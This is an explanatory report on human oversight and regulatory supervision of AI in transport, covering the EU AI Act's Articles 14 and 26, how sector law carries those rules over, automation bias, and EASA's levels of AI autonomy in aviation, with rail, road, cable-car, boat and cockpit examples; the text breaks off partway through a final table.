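# Human oversight of AI in safety-critical transport, and who supervises it

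## What human oversight means and who supervises transport

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system while it is in use. In transport, this person may be a pilot, a driver, a train dispatcher or an operator at a screen far from the vehicle. A much older safeguard is supervision by public authorities, which check the companies that build and run aircraft, cars, trains and ships, and can refuse or withdraw permission.

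The word "oversight" can mean watching a machine or checking a company, and some research uses it for both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow results over weeks and retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. These activities need separate names because they fail in different ways. A person who watches a machine exercises human oversight, and an authority that checks a company exercises supervision. Once a design is in use, an attentive dispatcher cannot repair flaws for which an authority should have rejected it, and the authority cannot hold a particular train at a red signal.

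The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems mainly in Article 14, which binds the provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name), and Article 26, which binds the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Most transport products are listed in Section B of Annex I, and the Act applies to them almost only through the law of each sector.

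### Article 14 at a dispatcher's desk

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a railway an AI system that tracks every train on a busy line and recommends which should go first when two will need the same track. It also warns when a route would lead a train towards a maintenance crew. The dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation. Accepted recommendations go to the signal setter, who handles the safety-related work on a smaller stretch of line and can still refuse them.

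The two-step arrangement comes from a real project, which Zieger and Richta (2025) describe in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. The German rail infrastructure manager was piloting the assistant in six areas with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. During the pilot, recommendations appeared in a separate window and dispatchers passed them on by telephone; accept and reject buttons were planned for a new control system. The assistant is mainly a mathematical optimisation model, and machine learning only gives it hints about where to search. DB InfraGO decided against a pure machine-learning approach, partly because it must treat train companies equally and could not easily explain such a system's choices. The invented system did learn its recommendations from past traffic, so its users cannot easily explain its choices.

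The warning about maintenance crews matters in deciding whether the system is high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, a safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A system that serves only efficiency or performance has no safety function in this sense, so a tool that merely improved punctuality might fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III would not cover it either, because its entry on critical infrastructure, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists it, includes road traffic but not rail.

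Article 14, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a dispatcher accepting all the system's advice unread during a storm. It is meant especially for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, have been applied. The provider therefore cannot sell a poor advisory system and rely on the dispatcher to catch its mistakes.

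Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds some into the product where this is technically feasible, such as a display that shows the trains involved, their location and the time left to act. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second dispatcher joins the desk when conflicts pile up. Article 13, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to describe these measures in the instructions for use, along with the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it.

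Paragraph 4 then lists what the overseeing person must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor (point a).** The dispatcher must know the system's capacities and limits and be able to spot anomalies. If the system learned mostly from ordinary weekdays, the dispatcher needs to know that its advice in heavy snow rests on little experience.
- **Remain aware of automation bias (point b).** This is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. After four hundred sound recommendations, a dispatcher may accept the next one without looking at the track plan.
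- **Interpret the output (point c).** "Hold train 1234" may mean that the system expects a crew on the line, or that holding the train saves others two minutes. The dispatcher has to be able to tell which.
- **Disregard, override or reverse it (point d).** Rejecting advice takes one click. Reversing an accepted recommendation takes a call to the signal setter, and once the train has passed the signal it may be too late.
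- **Intervene or stop (point e).** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For an adviser, that means the recommendations disappear and the dispatcher works by hand.

The last item is harder than it looks. Switching off the advisory software does not stop the trains, so the resulting state is safe only if the dispatcher can still manage that much traffic without help. If a railway used the software to run more trains per hour, or let manual skills fade, the button would still turn the software off but would not leave the railway in a safe state. The problem is more acute for an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply halt.

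Operators can also fail to override a system because they don't understand it well enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, discusses the Boeing 737 MAX in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An automatic function called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI, sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training on MCAS and struggled to override it in an emergency. The EDPS counts this among the causes of the two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

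### The deployer's part

Article 26 requires the railway to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The railway can still decide how to organise its own staff and resources. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system at their workplace. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market.

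Authority is the Article 26 requirement that an employer can most easily reduce to a formality. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to change its classifications. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade them. A dispatcher is in much the same position if they must justify to a superior every recommendation they reject but none that they accept.

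The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first three reasonably well. Neither mentions intentions, even though a punctuality bonus could draw a competent dispatcher's attention away from the maintenance crew.

The 2026 amendment softened the general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The stricter duty in Article 26, to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, has not changed.

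### Automation bias

Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation long before present-day AI. It is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

Experience offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among novices and experts alike. Explanations do not reliably help either. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Both studies concern medicine, and dispatchers work under different time pressure, so the size of the effect may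 differ for them. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that a clearer display, which serves point (c), will also serve point (b).

Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias has causes such as fatigue, workload, training and the social environment, most of which the deployer controls. They therefore argue that Article 26 should oblige deployers to act as well. They also fear that providers will treat a warning in the manual as enough. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

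Over-reliance on a machine is also hard to prove. One bad decision is rarely enough, since people err for other reasons. An investigator might find from the log that the dispatcher accepted nearly every recommendation within two seconds, but the log would look the same if the advice was good and the dispatcher was a quick expert. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert testimony about the working conditions. They also see the opposite risk, that a provider worried about liability might encourage users to distrust sound advice. On a railway, that would at least delay trains, and it could kill people if the dispatcher came to dismiss warnings about maintenance crews.

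### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

Engineers and lawyers often describe human oversight by the person's place in a control loop. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses "human in the loop" broadly, for any design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. A narrower usage is more helpful in transport. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person's decision, so a route doesn't change until the dispatcher accepts the change. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the railway let the software set routes directly and let the dispatcher cancel them, the dispatcher would move from in the loop to on the loop, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

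"No human present" is more ambiguous. It may mean that nobody is on board but a remote operator watches the vehicle from a control room, or that nobody watches it at all. Only the second case removes real-time human oversight.

The person's task differs between arrangements. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where the overseer notices a faulty output and decides whether to override it, from handover, where the overseer takes control because the system has failed or reached its limits. Handover requires the overseer to know what is happening at that moment, which is difficult after an uneventful hour. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983. Designers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task".

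A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, who was on the loop to monitor the road and intervene, was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that distraction had impaired the driver's ability to act in time. According to the EDPS, the NTSB also found that Uber's system did too little to detect and counter such distraction.

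In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses of AI. When a system acts faster than anyone can intervene, most of the protection would have to come from testing.

### When authorities act, and which ones

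Supervision begins before a product enters service. In **design approval**, an authority or an independent assessor examines documents and test results and decides whether the design meets the rules. The result is a type approval for a road vehicle or a type certificate for an aircraft. AI complicates this stage because a provider may retrain the system later. The AI Act covers such changes through the concept of a "substantial modification". In the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the software company planned yearly retraining for each new timetable and had it assessed at the start, the retraining need not count as a substantial modification.

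**Licensing** applies to companies and people. A railway infrastructure manager in the EU needs a safety authorisation, and train drivers and airline pilots need personal licences. Licensing directly affects human oversight, because the authority that sets the licence conditions decides what the person at the controls must know. The next stage is **inspection in use**, in which officials audit records, visit control rooms, order corrections and can suspend operations. Logs matter at this stage, and under the AI Act an authority can demand the logs a provider holds if it gives reasons.

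**Accident investigation** follows a crash or a near miss. EU law requires the bodies that investigate aviation and rail accidents to be independent of the sector's regulators. Their purpose is to prevent future accidents, and they leave blame and liability to the courts. They can recommend changes but cannot order them. The NTSB has the same role in the United States, which is why its findings on Uber's design could go beyond one driver's conduct.

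Several kinds of body share this work in the EU:

| Body | Main role |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Proposes laws and adopts the detailed rules under them; its AI Office enforces parts of the AI Act directly |
| EU agency | Provides technical expertise for one sector and, where the law gives it the power, approves products itself |
| National competent authority | Approves, inspects and sanctions in its field within one Member State |
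| Notified body | Independently tests and certifies products before sale, but cannot impose fines |

A national notifying authority assesses, appoints and monitors each notified body, which is often a private company. In the AI Act, "national competent authority" covers only notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities, a narrower meaning than in transport law. One railway could therefore answer to a rail safety authority for its operations and to another body for an AI tool in its personnel department.

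The AI Office is likely to have little direct authority over transport. The 2026 amendment gives it exclusive authority over AI systems that a provider builds on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and lets it impose fines and periodic penalty payments. But the amendment makes exceptions, particularly for sectors with their own supervision, and other companies that use such systems remain under national authorities.

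### From general law to technical rules

Laws such as the AI Act and the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, are too general to specify how quickly a warning must appear. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, therefore empower the Commission to add the details.

The Commission uses a **delegated act** to supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. The Parliament and the Council can each veto the act. Under the AI Act, they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. An **implementing act** sets uniform conditions for applying a law. A committee of Member State representatives usually controls the Commission's use of these acts, and the Parliament has no veto. Both kinds of act are binding.

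In aviation, the AI Act's human oversight requirements take effect through rules the Commission adopts under the Basic Regulation. The 2026 amendment changed seven articles of that regulation, five on implementing acts and two on delegated acts. When the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components under these articles, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act, which include Article 14 on human oversight. The duty to assign oversight to competent people with authority is in Article 26, which falls in Section 3, so the amendment does not cover it. Aviation's own rules on licences and operators have to impose that duty.

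Guidelines rank below both kinds of act. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2026) says that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Whether the Commission uses an act or guidelines can change what a company must do. For example, the Commission was due to adopt an implementing act prescribing a template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The 2026 amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers must still monitor their systems, but they may design the plan themselves.

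## How the EU AI Act leaves transport AI to sector law

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to companies that build driving systems for cars, signalling systems for trains or delivery drones, and no date in the Act will change that. The Act lists most transport products as exceptions. The Commission is supposed to add the Act's requirements to the law for each of these sectors when it revises the technical rules. The Act applies in full to a few transport products on another list. These include cable cars but not trains, a difference that has more to do with the history of EU product law than with risk.

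### What Article 2(2) leaves in force

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two conditions that make an AI system in a product high-risk under Article 6(1). The system must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

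Annex I has two sections because EU product law has two traditions. The laws in Section A follow a common model, the New Legislative Framework, under which the manufacturer declares that a product meets the rules and a notified body checks the riskier ones. Most laws in Section B have approval systems of their own. A high-risk AI system in a Section A product must meet all the Act's requirements. For Section B, Article 2(2), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, leaves only these provisions:

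- Article 6(1), the classification rule
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the transport laws, and Article 110, which adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions
- Article 111, on systems already on the market, and Article 112, on the Commission's reviews of the Act

Articles 57 to 59 concern regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's guidance. These articles apply only to the extent that a sector law has integrated the high-risk requirements. The rest of the Act does not apply, including Article 14, the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the fines. If a carmaker's lane-keeping software gave the driver no way to overrule it, the carmaker would not be breaking the AI Act, though it might be breaking vehicle law.

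The exclusion covers only high-risk systems, so the Act, read literally, imposes more duties on a car's voice assistant than on the software that steers the car. Article 2(2) does not exempt an assistant that finds radio stations, because it is not a safety component, and its provider must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

### The transport laws in Section B

Until July 2026, Section B contained only transport laws. The 2026 amendment added the Machinery Regulation, which has its own arrangement. For each of the eight transport laws, one article of the AI Act specifies when the Commission must consider the high-risk requirements:

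| Law in Section B | Subject | AI Act article | Commission measures concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 | Aviation security | 102 | Measures on security equipment |
| Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 | Agricultural and forestry vehicles | 103 | Delegated acts |
| Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 | Two- and three-wheelers, quadricycles | 104 | Delegated acts |
| Directive 2014/90/EU | Marine equipment | 105 | Technical specifications and testing standards |
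| Directive (EU) 2016/797 | Interoperability of the rail system | 106 | Delegated and implementing acts |
| Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | Approval of motor vehicles and trailers | 107 | Delegated acts |
| Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 (Basic Regulation) | Civil aviation | 108 | Delegated and implementing acts |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 | General safety of motor vehicles | 109 | Implementing acts |

Outside aviation, these laws regulate products. The Commission's duty does not cover the rules on who may drive a train or command a ship, even though those rules largely determine whether the person at the controls can oversee an AI system.

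The Annex I entry for the Basic Regulation is narrower than the others. It covers the design, production and sale of aircraft only "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. On that wording, an AI system in an airliner's cockpit is not part of an Annex I product, so it cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1). The Commission's draft guidelines mention "products in the automotive and aviation sectors" but omit this limit.

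Article 108 and the 2026 amendment make the limit less important because they change the Basic Regulation itself. The sentence they insert covers AI safety components in general, with no exception for crewed aircraft. The limit still affects testing, because Article 60a is open only to Section B products, so a drone manufacturer can use it but an airliner manufacturer apparently cannot.

### How far "taken into account" binds the Commission

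For every sector in the table, Articles 102 to 109 use nearly the same wording as the 2026 aviation amendments: the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) "shall be taken into account". This duty generally depends on the definition of a safety component, not on the high-risk class, so it can apply before Article 6(1) does in 2028.

There is a good case for reading the phrase as a duty to carry the requirements over. According to a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law) in the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. According to another, the new aviation provisions are meant to ensure that the Commission's rules fully cover the high-risk requirements. Article 2(2) also makes the sandbox articles depend on this integration, which implies that it will happen. These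 passages would make little sense if the Commission could consider Article 14 and then disregard it.

The treatment of machinery supports a weaker reading. For machinery, the same amendment obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts, ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected" in them, and have them apply by 2 August 2028. According to a recital, the deadline is meant to avoid a legal gap. Parliament and the Council could evidently have written a firm obligation with a date for transport, but they did not. They also chose a stronger phrase for the opinions of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the Member States sit. The Commission must take "utmost account" of those opinions when it issues guidance on monitoring plans.

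Under the recital on aviation, the Commission should also start from the sector's specific technical and regulatory features and not interfere with its existing authorities. Article 112 contains a similar instruction for later changes to any Section B law. Recitals help to interpret a law but create no obligations of their own.

The text is best read as requiring the Commission to examine each requirement and have a reason for leaving one out. If the Commission wrote rules for an AI system that brakes a car in an emergency, it could reasonably decide that a driver has no time to interpret the system's output, and require more testing instead. If it wrote rules for AI that drives trains and never considered human oversight, a Member State could ask the Court of Justice to annul them and would have a fair chance of success.

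Timing is the bigger weakness. The duty arises only when the Commission adopts a measure, and Articles 102 to 109 do not require it to adopt one, so it could leave a sector's rules unchanged for years without breaching the AI Act.

The formula is also narrower than the machinery provision. For transport, the Commission need only consider Section 2, but for machinery it must also reflect Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting of serious incidents). Sector laws have their own rules on several of these matters, but the AI Act does not require the Commission to check whether those rules work for software that a provider retrains.

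Until the Commission acts, sector law applies as it stands. A vehicle still needs type approval and a train authorisation, and an authority can refuse either on safety grounds, but not because the design falls short of Article 14. After 2 August 2028, Article 6(1) will classify some of these systems as high-risk, but that classification will not by itself impose any obligations on their manufacturers.

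### Safety components after the 2026 amendment

The old definition of a safety component already covered safety functions and dangerous failures, but it did not define "safety function". The amendment ties the term to the provider's intended purpose. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems that serve only convenience, automation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

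The test of failure limits the provider's control over the classification. A provider can describe a steering aid as a comfort feature in the instructions for use, but this does not change what happens if the aid steers into oncoming traffic. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the danger must be more than theoretical. The evidence would come from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. A false alarm or a late signal may count as a failure.

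Under another new paragraph, products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1). Transport equipment with a radio link therefore does not become high-risk merely because a notified body has to check its use of the spectrum.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal, and parts of them are already out of date. For example, their list of the articles that apply to Section B products omits Article 60a. Market surveillance authorities are still likely to use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

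### Testing under national frameworks

Before the amendment, the Act's rules on real-world testing outside a sandbox covered only Annex III systems. The amendment extended them to Section A products and created Article 60a for Section B. A Member State may now let companies test AI in vehicles, trains or drones to find out whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A company can therefore test a driving system against the human oversight requirement before any rule requires the system to meet it.

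Member States do not have to offer such testing, but any that do must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the sector's authority agree on a test plan, and the authorities that manage roads, tracks and other infrastructure must cooperate and remove practical obstacles. The tests must comply with sector law, but sector law must not impede them "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". It is unclear how a vehicle authority should apply both requirements to a prototype that fails a type-approval rule.

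Article 60a takes most of its safeguards from Article 60, which governs tests of other high-risk systems. Tests may last up to six months, with one extension of up to another six, and qualified people with the necessary training and authority must oversee them. Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions, but Article 60a omits this condition. The omission is understandable for vehicles, since nobody can reverse a lane change that has already caused a collision. But a safety driver can disregard a planned manoeuvre by taking the wheel, and a national framework could still require that drivers be able to do so.

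### The new dates

Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* describes this delay as a key reason why the amendment passed so quickly. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

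Article 111 gives older designs further relief. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption may matter more than the postponement for AI used for a decade or more. A provider that puts a product on the market in July 2028 could still be selling it, unchanged and exempt, in 2035. The exemption also gives the provider a reason not to improve the design, although safety software usually benefits from updates.

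### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but Article 75 makes two exceptions that exclude most transport AI. One covers AI systems related to Annex I products, and the other the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, including those for road traffic. If a company built its own general-purpose model into a car or a traffic-light controller, national authorities would supervise the resulting system. The wording "related to products" includes no mention of safety, so the first exception probably also covers a dashboard voice assistant.

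The exceptions do not apply to AI that forms part of a very large online platform. Google Maps has been such a platform since 2023, so the AI Office supervises AI in its route advice, even though drivers follow that advice on the road. Because the aviation entry is narrow, an airliner cockpit assistant built on its maker's own general-purpose model does not clearly belong to an Annex I product. The AI Office might then have exclusive authority over the assistant but hardly any obligations to enforce.

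Where the AI Office is in charge, it can demand documents, enter business premises, question staff, order corrections and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must answer within four months, but it may decline to act if it gives reasons.

Member States have been slow to set up national authorities. Each had to notify the Commission by 2 August 2025 of a single point of contact, the authority that others approach about the AI Act. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Some of the other states may have chosen authorities without notifying the Commission. Denmark still had no national AI supervisor on 6 August 2026, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej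 mangler* (2026), a report in the newspaper B.T.

The delay affects traffic lights more than cars. Vehicle, rail and aviation authorities already exist and will keep their tasks under sector law, but road traffic systems depend on an authority that each Member State has to appoint under the AI Act.

### Four systems sorted

The following four systems all affect people's safety on the move, but they fall under different laws and authorities:

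| AI system | Main law | Who checks | Start of the AI Act's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping in a car | Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144 | National type-approval authority before sale, vehicle market surveillance authority afterwards | No date; only through Commission rules |
| Traffic-light control | AI Act, Annex III, point 2 | Provider before sale, national AI market surveillance authority afterwards | 2 December 2027 |
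| Platform camera for a cable car | AI Act and Regulation (EU) 2016/424 | Notified body before sale, cableway market surveillance authority afterwards | 2 August 2028 |
| Autopilot in a recreational boat | AI Act and Directive 2013/53/EU | Notified body for many boats, market surveillance authority for recreational craft afterwards | 2 August 2028, if high-risk |

The Commission's draft guidelines use lane assistance as an example of a safety component because its failure could cause a collision. Cars also need type approval, which meets Article 6(1)'s condition of third-party assessment, so the system is high-risk. But vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I, so Article 2(2) removes the requirements that would normally apply to a high-risk system.

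The remaining duty falls on the Commission when it writes vehicle rules. Article 109 has little relevance to a lane-keeping aid, because it concerns the part of Regulation 2019/2144 on automated vehicles, and a lane-keeping aid leaves the driver in charge. Article 107, on delegated acts under the approval regulation, is more relevant. Until the Commission adopts such an act, the approval authority uses only vehicle rules to judge the driver's ability to overrule the system.

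Software that adjusts traffic lights is not part of an Annex I product in this example, so it could only be high-risk under Annex III. The European Commission counts a system as a safety component if it monitors traffic and changes the lights in response, but not if it only analyses traffic flow and triggers no change on the road. Authorities should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a city might argue that its conventional signal controller already blocks conflicting green lights, whatever the AI recommends.

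Under the draft, the system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that the Member State has identified as a critical entity under Directive (EU) 2022/2557. The same software could be high-risk in a capital and unregulated in a small town, although a wrong signal is equally dangerous in both. The provider may not know which customers are critical entities, because they do not have to disclose their status. The Commission suggests that providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that buyers can require compliance by contract without saying why.

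Requiring a control-room operator to approve each change does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Commission treats human oversight as something a high-risk system needs. If the system is high-risk, the provider checks its own compliance, since among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need a notified body. A road authority that bought its system before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless the provider significantly changes the design sooner.

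Suppose a camera system watches a cable car's boarding platform and stops the cable when a passenger falls. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The cableway regulation also defines that term, but according to the Commission only the AI Act's definition counts. Under the regulation, a notified body must assess safety components and subsystems, such as drives and brakes. Since the regulation is in Section A, the AI Act's whole high-risk regime applies. The provider must design the system so that an attendant can understand and override it, and the cable car company must assign a competent person with the authority to override it.

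By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify in delegated acts where it can limit the Act's requirements because Section A laws contain equivalent rules. It may limit Article 14 but not the company's duty under Article 26. Notified bodies already appointed for cableways can assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

On a recreational boat, an autopilot that steers around other vessels is a safety component, as lane-keeping is, because its failure could cause a collision. It is high-risk under Article 6(1) if the boat is designed for the open sea, because Directive 2013/53/EU requires an outside body to be involved in assessing such craft. For craft meant for sheltered waters, such as small lakes, the manufacturer can carry out the whole assessment itself, and the autopilot then falls outside Article 6(1).

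Autopilots on coastal boats under 12 metres are harder to classify. The boats' manufacturers can carry out their own assessment if they follow harmonised (officially recognised) technical standards on stability and buoyancy. The Commission's draft treats self-assessment with compulsory standards as equivalent to an outside assessment, which would make the autopilot high-risk. But the draft describes standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, and the directive's condition covers only stability and buoyancy.

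A high-risk autopilot must meet Article 14, so its designer has to give the person at the helm a way to understand and override it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to put a competent person in charge of the autopilot. This duty applies to a charter company that sails a yacht with paying guests, but not to a family on holiday in its own yacht, because a person who uses AI for a purely private purpose is not a deployer.

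## What EASA asks of people who oversee AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the general demands of Article 14 into technical requirements. EASA certifies aircraft designs and drafts the detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under the Basic Regulation. Its first concept paper on AI, published in December 2021, covered only systems that assist a person. Issue 2, in March 2024, added systems that decide and act while a person watches. Draft specifications followed in November 2025, and a proposed Issue 3 extended the guidance in June 2026 to operations with nobody present.

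None of these documents is binding. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2) offers a first set of objectives until formal rules exist. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because EASA can apply the objectives to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how one applicant must handle a novel problem. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its early concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements for design features that the ordinary rules do not cover.

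### From Level 0 to Level 3B

EASA's scale measures how much of a decision passes from a person to an AI system. EASA (2026) sets out the four main levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The sublevels below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed Issue 3. The examples only illustrate the definitions, though several resemble use cases in Issue 2.

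| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Is anyone present? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No decision depends on the system | Nothing to override | Nobody interacts with it | Software analyses engine data in the background |
| 1A | The person | The person can ignore the output | Yes | A controller sees a forecast of how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | The person, with advice | The person can reject the advice | Yes | A cockpit aid suggests the next radio frequency |
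| 2A | The system, in pursuit of the person's goal | The person, at any time | Yes | An aircraft taxis itself to the gate while a pilot watches |
| 2B | The system and the person, in pursuit of a shared goal | The person, at any time | Yes | A virtual co-pilot divides tasks with the pilot and changes the division as the flight develops |
| 3A | The system | A person at a distance | Remotely | A cargo aircraft flies itself and alerts a ground station when it needs help |
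| 3B | The system | Nobody | No | A delivery drone flies without anyone following it |

This scale covers systems that infer their outputs from training data or encoded knowledge. It excludes ordinary autopilots because programmers wrote every rule they follow.

Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether a person has direct contact with the system. A climb forecast written to a log file would be Level 0, and the same forecast on a controller's screen would be Level 1A. The change at Level 2 matters more for human oversight, because the system no longer needs approval to act and the pilot moves from in the loop to on the loop. At Level 2B the person still carries most of the responsibility, according to mefby, whereas a Level 3 system has full authority to decide and act.

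The levels do not determine how many pilots an aircraft needs, which EASA examined in a separate study of single-pilot operations. They also do not indicate how dangerous a mistake would be, so EASA assesses the severity of failures separately. A Level 1 system can give lethal advice, while a Level 3B drone over an empty field may put only its parcel at risk.

In a 2024 paper, EASA aimed for Level 2 to be in use around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. Its September 2026 description of the levels contains no dates.

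### What the pilot or controller needs

The human-factors chapter of Issue 2 has five parts: operational explainability, human-AI teaming, interface style, error management and failure management. In its 2026 paper, EASA describes human oversight as "a clear and workable human role" that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It adds that merely placing a human in the loop is not enough. Automatic taxiing shows what these requirements could mean in a cockpit.

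If the aircraft stops halfway to the gate, the pilot needs to know at once whether it has stopped for a fuel truck or has lost track of its position. Giving the pilot that information is operational explainability. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes the Issue 2 definition of explainability, in which EASA calls for information "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". A full account of the neural network's calculations would be useless to the pilot at that moment. Engineers and accident investigators need more technical detail, so EASA treats development explainability separately and expects the system to record data.

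Shared situation awareness becomes important at Level 2B. If a controller announces by radio that a taxiway has closed, the pilot knows about it, but the system may not have that information. A good design displays the route the system is about to take and gives the pilot a quick way to correct it before the aircraft turns.

An alert has to leave the pilot enough time to decide. If rain is blurring the cameras, a warning after the aircraft has left the centre line comes too late. The override should work through controls the pilot would reach for anyway, such as the brakes. To recover after an override, the pilot has to work out where the aircraft is, check that the controller's clearance still applies, and taxi by hand. Pilots need to practise this, and automatic taxiing would remove much of their everyday practice.

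By subject, EASA's objectives correspond closely to the abilities in Article 14(4):

| Article 14(4) | EASA's topic | In automatic taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Operational explainability and training | The pilot knows that the cameras work poorly in snow |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Over-reliance | Simulator sessions include a wrong turn that the pilot must catch |
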